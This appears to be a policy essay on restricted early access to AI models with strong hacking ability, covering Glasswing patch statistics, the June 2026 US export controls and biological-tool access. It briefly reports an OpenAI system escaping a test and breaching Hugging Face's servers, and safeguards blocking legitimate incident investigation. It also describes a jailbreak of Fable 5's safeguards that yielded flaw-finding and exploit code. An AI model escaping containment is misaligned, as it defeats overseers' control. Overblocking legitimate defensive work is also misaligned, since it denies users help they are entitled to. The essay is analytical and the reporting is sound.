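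Mozilla is the best example of a head start working as intended. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla writes the browser, fixes it and delivers the updates, so it had to wait for others only at the last step, when users install them. Anthropic reports that Palo Alto Networks also shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

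How many flaws get fixed may depend more on who repairs them than on which model finds them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. Within three weeks, customers had used it with the weaker public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two groups were dealing with different bugs, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

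Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had so far been rated critical or high. That is roughly triple the May figure of 10,000, which counted only serious flaws and so can't be compared with the 129,000.

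The partners did most of this counting themselves, and Anthropic collected the results in a survey. Because a limited number of partners took part, Anthropic called the total an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to check. Partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer, in which case extrapolating from their answers would overstate the impact. The totals also count every flaw that partners found, whether or not they have repaired it or customers have installed the update.

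Outsiders can examine the open-source figures more easily because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of individual findings. Bruce Schneier had complained about the lack of such detail when the first results came out. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was simply asking for trust.

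Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims several times. In November he counted 217 findings marked as fixed, or 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, and called this a staggering failure. Measuring against all candidates makes the result look worse than it is, because nobody has yet checked most of them. Anthropic's own figure of 629 patches is 12% of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, which is still a low rate.

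The two counts also differ on whether repairs have stalled. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, and by November it listed 629, an increase of about half. Anthropic reveals details in the ledger only after a disclosure window closes, so recent patches could be missing, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity suspects that the company hasn't reviewed its data carefully enough.

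Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. He also took the jump in duplicates from 2 to nearly 1,700 as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic delayed its reports, but that is probably wrong. In November the company had to lower its total of reported findings because so many were duplicates, so it had apparently sent some maintainers the same bug more than once. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic told them, which is better evidence of delay.

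Garrity's comparison of severity ratings casts more doubt on the headline figures. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory, so these flaws may not be typical. But Anthropic found a similar gap in May, when reviewers confirmed a serious rating for 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. A count of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings could therefore be far too high.

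Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl reports had not gone through that review, so Stenberg's verdicts don't directly contradict that rate.

VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that lets a stranger read a website's database. Garrity thinks the low number undermines the claim that these flaws were dangerous. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, because the aim was to fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

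### How much of a head start defenders can use

Delays use up defenders' head start. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers catch up six months after a developer announces a restricted model, that admitting and equipping defenders takes one month, and that a repair takes three months from discovery to reach users.

Usable time = head start − time to admit and equip defenders − time for a repair to reach users

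Usable time = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 months

Defenders have the model for five months before attackers get the same capability at the end of month six. Repairs take three months to reach users, so defenders can close in time only the flaws they find in their first two months, by the end of month three. Flaws they find later are still open when attackers catch up.

In this example, making repairs one month faster helps as much as delaying attackers by a month. The developer has little control over when other developers catch up, and faster repairs would also help with every later model. If repairs took five months, defenders would fix no flaws in time, however good they were at finding them.

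The organizations that joined Glasswing in June came close to that situation. Anthropic announced the expansion on June 2, and Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than three months later. If their repairs took three months to reach users, even a flaw found on June 2 would still have been open when the weights came out. Many of them had to pass Anthropic's security requirements first, which left less time. The original partners had been using the model since before April 7, so they had a far better chance of fixing flaws in time.

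The formula also assumes that defenders can repair any number of flaws at once. Suppose they find 1,000 flaws a month. Without a limit on repairs, they would close 2,000 of the 5,000 they find before attackers catch up. If only 400 repairs a month can reach users, they would close 800.

Closing 800 flaws might be enough if they include all the serious ones. If a quarter of the flaws are serious, as in the October totals, defenders would find 500 serious ones in the first two months and could close them all. But they would have to know which ones are serious, so the disagreement between Claude and the maintainers matters, because repairing harmless bugs first delays repairs to dangerous ones.

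### Renewing the head start with each model

If the developer also restricts its next model, defenders get another head start, this time on the flaws that only the new model can find.

Suppose a new restricted model appears every six months and each one uncovers 5,000 more flaws. If defenders can repair 5,000 in six months, they stay at most one model behind. If they can repair only 3,000, 2,000 are left over each time, and after four models 8,000 remain open. Attackers can find most of these with older models they already have, and restricting the fifth model does not prevent that. Defenders may even be worse off if the new model's findings distract them from repairing older flaws.

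So far, open-source software looks more like the second case. Between May and November, Anthropic's total of reported findings rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, or about one patch for every seven new reports. The comparison is rough, because some reports were recent and others weren't real vulnerabilities.

Better models could also speed up repairs. Anthropic says many partners use Mythos to write patches and check new code before release, and the company tries to send maintainers a proposed fix with each report. Checking code before release is especially useful because flaws caught then don't need patches later. If software contains a finite number of flaws, as in Alex Stamos's optimistic scenario, the backlog could eventually shrink even if maintainers fall behind at first. But someone still has to test model-written patches, and a hospital still has to find a time to restart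 its machines.

### Defenders who get less protection

Most organizations outside Glasswing have to rely on patches from companies that have access. That works well for a small business whose email and accounts run on a large cloud service, because the provider installs the updates. A business that runs its own old server gets no benefit until someone there updates it.

Volunteer maintainers can get help finding flaws, but many need more people to fix them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) accepts established projects that are critical to security, and new projects usually don't qualify. The service is also meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This makes sense, since more reports don't help a maintainer who can't get through the existing ones, but it means the projects furthest behind are the least likely to benefit.

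When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered mostly usage credits, along with $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits can pay for a model to find flaws and write patches, but not for a volunteer to take a month off work to review those patches.

When a medical device has a flaw, the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. Anthropic accepts that hard-to-update software can't always meet its new deadlines, so such flaws may stay open longest where an attack could do the most harm. Backups and other precautions can protect a hospital in the meantime, but they also require staff.

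Poorer countries may have less access to the model itself. The June group came from a little over 15 countries, although most of its members provide infrastructure to many other countries and Anthropic planned to expand much further. A ministry in a country with no members still gets the same Windows patches as everyone else if it runs a supported version. Software that a local company wrote for the country's tax office or regional banks is more exposed, because partners might never scan it, while attackers with an open-weight model can scan it at any time.

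Protecting the largest targets first could also push criminals toward smaller ones. A gang that can no longer break into a well-defended bank may try a school or a town council instead. The number of attacks might then stay the same while the damage shifts to organizations with less money to recover from it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The first serious test came after Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks led Nathan Lambert to take back his claim that an early open release of Mythos would have been "fine". In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

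Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so October's daily rate was about eight times as high. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

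These reports measure different things. A wave of critical vulnerabilities may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, which was the aim of Glasswing, though attackers can also learn from each announcement where to look. The Japanese figure is a count of reports, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many of them. AI may have played a part in many of the Japanese cases, but nobody has established how many. The FBI's warning is about targeting, not how often the attackers got in. Still, it would be surprising if all four happened at about the same time by chance.

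On one reading, defenders' head start ended before they had fixed enough. A downloadable model close to Mythos Preview appeared at the end of August, and the British agency dates the rise in attacks to September. By early November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The organizations that joined Glasswing in June had barely begun repairs when attackers got GLM-5.3, and most of the world's defenders had never had access to Mythos.

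On the other reading, the head start prevented something worse. Firefox and many other widely used products had received unusually many fixes by the end of the summer, and an open release in April would have come before most of them. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 published flaws fits this account, as does the British agency's view that the attackers were using familiar methods.

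The familiar methods also suggest that restricted access may have had little effect on these attacks. A company that leaves a server badly configured or ignores last year's updates is vulnerable to an attacker with a much weaker model, and finding thousands of unknown flaws doesn't protect it. Criminals may have got better at using cheap models and automated tools in the autumn regardless of GLM-5.3's release.

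No comparison case could settle this, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which Anthropic released Mythos to everyone in April or kept it entirely to itself. Comparing Glasswing's partners with other organizations doesn't help much, because Anthropic chose the partners for their importance and they have always attracted attackers. The partners' patches also protect outsiders who use the same software. If attackers switch to weaker targets, the partners will look safer even if the world as a whole is no safer.

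Anthropic's ledger could eventually allow a narrower test. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed, and it reveals those details once the disclosure window closes. Researchers will then be able to look for flaws that criminals exploited after Anthropic found them but before anyone fixed them. Some dates will be hard to verify because Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, and victims never notice some attacks. But if researchers still find many of these flaws, it would mean that defenders had the knowledge they needed and didn't use it in time.

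## Government control over who gets access

Governments can cut short the head start that early access provides. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced a large expansion of Project Glasswing, a US government order led the company to switch off its newest Mythos model for everyone. A set of American organizations regained access first.

That summer, some officials wanted fewer people to have access to the strongest models, while security experts and AI companies wanted more defenders to have it. The White House also wanted a say in who the users were, regardless of how many there were.

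### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 with technology executives present, but called off the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. It also gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer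 and the government could then choose those partners together.

The order's text places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, so the government gets the model first, the partners second and the public last. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The same order also promotes wider access. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

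The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order couldn't have authorized it without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the trusted-partner tier.

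### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

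The Commerce Department used export controls, which require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. According to The Edge Singapore, the department imposed the controls through a private letter to Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

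The executive order disclaimed any power to license models, but ten days later another part of the government imposed a license requirement under a different authority. A company that declines a "voluntary" request now has to consider that it might get a similar letter.

Anthropic would have needed to know which users were American to obey the directive and keep serving them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the directive allowed an American in Paris to use Fable 5 but not a French engineer in Ohio.

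Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig notes that the rule could apply to internal tools and AI agents that pass prompts to the model. When a bank's coding tool sends a request, the model's developer can see which account to bill but usually can't tell the nationality of the employee who typed it.

Even a very good check would have let through many foreign nationals. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and a new check stopped 99.9%, the other 100,000 could still have used the model, and each could have put Anthropic in breach of the directive. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which could have kept some engineers from working on a repair.

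The immediate harm to defenders was probably modest, because the directive named only the two newest models and Anthropic said its others were unaffected. But the episode came close to the lockdown in Boaz Barak's "hot mess" scenario, even though the trigger was only a report about a jailbreak, not a terrorist attack.

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

The report came from researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

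The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone who learned the workaround could have used the model that Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

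Anthropic said the technique was much more limited and amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

Alex Stamos agreed with Anthropic after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Stamos had supported Project Glasswing in April, so he doesn't oppose restrictions in general.

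Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing special out of Fable, but weaker evidence that nobody could have. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on a flaw that only Mythos can exploit. The government may also have had reasons it couldn't share, such as the suspicion, reported by Semafor, that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen.

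The two sides also seem to have disagreed about what safeguards are for. Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get some blocked requests through without unlocking anything dangerous, and Anthropic thinks this is what happened. It doesn't believe anyone can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and it said that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

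Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so part of the burden of the settlement fell on honest users. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and Anthropic has invited criticism of it. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

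- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can learn it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the other two, because it mostly consisted of asking the model. A government that cared most about how quickly a technique could spread might therefore still have been alarmed. A shared scale would at least show where the two sides disagreed.

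### The releases of June 26 and the end of the controls

On June 26, OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but released it only to a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested this limit and that OpenAI shared the participants' names with it. O'Brien reports that the group consisted of about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved them one by one.

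OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company complied because it thought this was the surest route to a wide release within weeks. It had also just seen the government take its main rival's newest models off the market.

Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A few organizations could now use the more dangerous version, while nobody could use the safer one. This odd result makes sense if the government trusted the approved organizations more than it trusted Fable's filters. Anthropic had also held in April that vetting users is safer than filtering requests.

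The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which removed the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more widely around July 9, after CAISI had evaluated the model and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

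| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Small number of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Nobody | Small group of US organizations | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | Public | Set of US organizations | Approved customers |
| About July 9 | Public | Set of US organizations, with more under discussion | Public |

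Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's conditions: it would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It said it would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and share its misuse reports before publishing them. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

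A dispute over one jailbreak thus led to lasting arrangements for models that didn't exist yet. Some of these arrangements are sensible, and Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. But it agreed to the terms while it couldn't sell its best product, so its agreement is weak evidence that it would have accepted them freely.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

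In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse called for by the June order, through which government and companies find and fix software flaws together. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would also have the White House approve which companies can use new models. One of CNBC's sources said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval, which left company-run programs like Glasswing in doubt.

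A White House official denied this and told CNBC that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The June order describes something in between, in which companies and the government choose partners together. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company that proposes names and waits until officials raise no objection has still formally made the decision itself. A company admitting a partner over the government's objection would be clearer evidence that companies decide, but none of these accounts includes such a case.

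The criteria are even less clear. Under the order, early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, a standard that thousands of organizations could meet. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

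Even they didn't get a copy of the final text. Officials showed it to them at a meeting but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The text had no process for companies to report incidents to the public when an unreleased model causes harm.

Small developers suspect that the secrecy favors large ones. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports concern that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

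The plan also exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 5, 2026). This avoids burdening small developers, and the government couldn't recall a downloaded model anyway. But if open models catch up, officials could end up controlling access to a capability that anyone can download. The trusted partners would then lose their head start, however carefully officials had chosen them. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than four weeks after that report.

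By September, membership had become one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies didn't know how to get it. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unsettled questions, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

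It is unclear whether any of this had changed by December. The government's role is clearest in Anthropic's rules, under which Anthropic and the government jointly review applicants for the company's top tier. Those rules at least specify what kinds of organization can apply and what work they may do.

### Pressure to widen access

Critics of tight access have their best example in a July attack, when an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, which an investigator has to show the model.

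The team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Within hours, the team had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, a job that usually takes days. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) uses the case to argue that the rules bind American defenders while attackers use whatever works. Ondrejka is the technology chief of a company that sells AI software to the military, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules.

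Ondrejka points out that a Trump memorandum of June 5 had already promised national security staff the most capable models "without delay". He also accepts that verified access has risks, since an intruder can steal an approved user's credentials.

The Hugging Face case shows a weakness in any list that officials draw up in advance. They will tend to choose obviously important organizations, but nobody knows which company an attacker will hit next. A victim that isn't on the list needs access within hours. Anthropic later aimed to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, but even that would be slow during a break-in.

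### Allied governments

Lifting the export controls didn't give allies equal access. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to a broader group of partners at home and abroad. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to build its own AI. The think tank newsletter Technopolitik raised the same problem for other countries. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks of the order, the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

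In September, the restrictions extended to the UK, America's closest partner in testing AI. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organizations.

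An American official gave two reasons: the government wants to make sure US systems are secure before partners get a model, and the developers are American companies. The first is the usual argument for giving defenders a head start, applied here to the US government. But it is hard to see how a few British testers would endanger American networks unless the model leaked from the institute.

The delay also hurts the United States. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and its measurements of Mythos Preview were among the best evidence that Anthropic's warnings were serious. A developer benefits from a second team that might notice what the first missed. If the British see a model only after Americans have started using it, they may find its problems too late.

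In *AI 2027*, America's allies get only outdated models. Britain faced a much milder restriction in September, because the White House asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But the delay restarts with each new model, and an ally that is always waiting for the previous model to clear review may never test the current one.

### The case for state control and the case against it

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that AI companies don't know enough about the threat to decide alone whom to help first. The government has classified intelligence about who is attacking, and it knows which systems its agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. A company might prioritize a famous software vendor over an obscure supplier that matters more to the power grid.

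The government also has its own software, which Glasswing's partners don't search, so only its agencies are in a position to find and fix the flaws in it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House to negotiate agreements with developers that guarantee priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models. The agreements would include cheaper models too, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. They would also cover the security of the model weights and of any flaws found in federal networks.

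Nearly all of this gives more defenders access. It doesn't require the government to approve every other customer, so it is stronger support for the parts of the June order that widen access than for the restrictions that followed.

Accountability is another reason to involve the state. Voters can remove a government that protects the wrong people, but they have no such power over Anthropic. A government can also apply one rule to every developer in the country, which no company can do. But voters can judge a government only if they know what it is doing, and a secret list chosen by unknown criteria gives them less information than Anthropic's published rules do.

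It also matters which part of the state decides. The order gave the NSA the central technical role, and the NSA has sometimes used software flaws for spying instead of having them fixed. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which helps hospitals and utilities protect themselves, was missing from the White House's AI security task force in October. If the agency that knows small defenders best is left out, the argument from the government's superior knowledge is weaker.

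Critics on the right and left reached similar conclusions about the order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, without any law, process, or oversight.

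Such discretion invites favoritism. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that when only the government stands between a developer and its revenue, an administration can demand concessions, which might be reasonable at first but later extend to what a model is allowed to say. O'Brien reports that Trump has also suggested the government might own part of the leading AI companies. The government would then profit from some of the firms whose releases it reviews.

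Anthropic's wider dispute with the administration makes this fear more concrete. The Pentagon had labeled the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. Neither ruling concerned the June directive, but a company in such a dispute has reason to doubt that officials will judge its models only on their risks.

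Favoritism doesn't explain everything that happened in June. OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did and still had to limit its release. Officials can be expected to want control over a product that its own maker describes as dangerous. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for telling Washington in April that he had created a cyber weapon, though Sacks also thinks there was some truth in the warning.

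Sudden reversals may do the most practical damage. A hospital group that builds its defenses around a model has to plan for losing access without warning, so it may choose a weaker model that nobody can switch off. If many defenders do that, restrictions meant to protect American networks will push those networks toward foreign open-weight models, as they did at Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's draft bill and what a lasting rule would need

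Anthropic accepts some forms of state control. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws and would not require the organizations that evaluate models to have a license.

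Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and their criticism has some merit. It is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when nobody has used the model yet, and much of the harm from a model like Mythos might come from thousands of ordinary break-ins that never add up to a catastrophe. Unlicensed evaluators could be incompetent, or too friendly to the developers who hire them. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

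Even so, the court requirement would have forced the government in June to show a judge why a bypass that found minor flaws threatened a catastrophe. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost. Whether that counts for or against the bill depends on what the classified evidence contained.

Congress could set a lower standard while still requiring judicial review. It might let the government stop a release immediately but make the order expire after two weeks unless a court, in a closed hearing if necessary, found that the evidence supported it. The June 12 directive would then have needed a court's approval by June 26 to stay in force. Officials could still act quickly on secret intelligence, but they couldn't hold a model back indefinitely without convincing someone outside the administration.

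Some parts of a durable rule already exist. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order creates a government test for dangerous models, which any workable mandatory system would need. The test can reasonably stay classified, since developers could otherwise tailor their models to it and attackers could learn from it. Those reasons for secrecy don't apply to the rules for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing the rules would let a rejected utility learn what to fix and would make it easier to notice if officials were favoring their friends.

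Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration in October for mandatory standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Independent testing would have been particularly useful in June, when the main public evidence about Fable's safeguards came from the company that built them.

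A better rule would also base its restrictions on something a developer can check. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, but it could identify vetted organizations or block a specific kind of request for everyone. Either step would have left Fable 5 available for ordinary work. Allies would need their own route to early access, with agreed security standards and a fixed maximum delay. Otherwise, they would have good reason to rely on models that Washington can't switch off.

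## Restricted access in biology

AI companies restrict their models' biological abilities in much the same way as their hacking abilities, with strict filters for the public and looser ones for vetted professionals. But the argument for giving defenders a head start in cybersecurity assumes that they can fix the flaws they find. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices, and there is no equivalent way to update the human immune system.

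General AI models such as Claude can explain research and help plan it. Biological AI tools are specialized models that learn from biological data to predict things like a protein's shape or to design new molecules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework gives the example of tools that show how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers could use such a tool, but so could someone designing a more harmful variant.

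### Four differences from cybersecurity

A software exploit stops working once users patch the flaw it targets, but a dangerous pathogen design has no equivalent fix. A vaccine or treatment can reduce the harm, but it usually works against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and people have to receive it.

One biological defense is software that companies making DNA to order can use to check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that tested whether AI tools could disguise such sequences well enough to pass these checks. Some of the study's data and tools could help an attacker do the same, so Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to them. The makers of the screening software can repair such gaps, much as Mozilla repaired Firefox.

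Most other biological defenses take far longer to build. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from discovering a drug target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorization.

Biological attacks require physical work, which favors defenders. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak points out that a biological attacker needs materials, a way to manufacture the weapon and a way to spread it, without anyone noticing. He uses this to explain why such attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common. But he also thinks that lack of knowledge holds back biological attackers more than chemical or nuclear ones, because many of them could get the equipment. A model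 that supplied the missing knowledge would therefore matter more in biology than in those fields.

The number of defenders who have to act varies more in biology than in software. Only the companies that sell DNA need to screen orders, though an attacker needs just one that doesn't. A vaccination campaign needs factories, regulators, clinics and a willing public. Stay-at-home orders can slow a pandemic before any medicine exists, but they depend on nearly every household complying.

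Barak, who expects AI to favor cyber defenders in the long run, is less sure about biology.

### Programs for vetted life scientists

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on April 16, 2026. At first only qualified business customers in the United States could apply, and the early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. Since September, eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply. OpenAI looks for applicants that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have good internal oversight and secure systems that only approved staff can use.

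In one test, Dyno Therapeutics had the model predict how unpublished RNA sequences would behave. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores from human experts.

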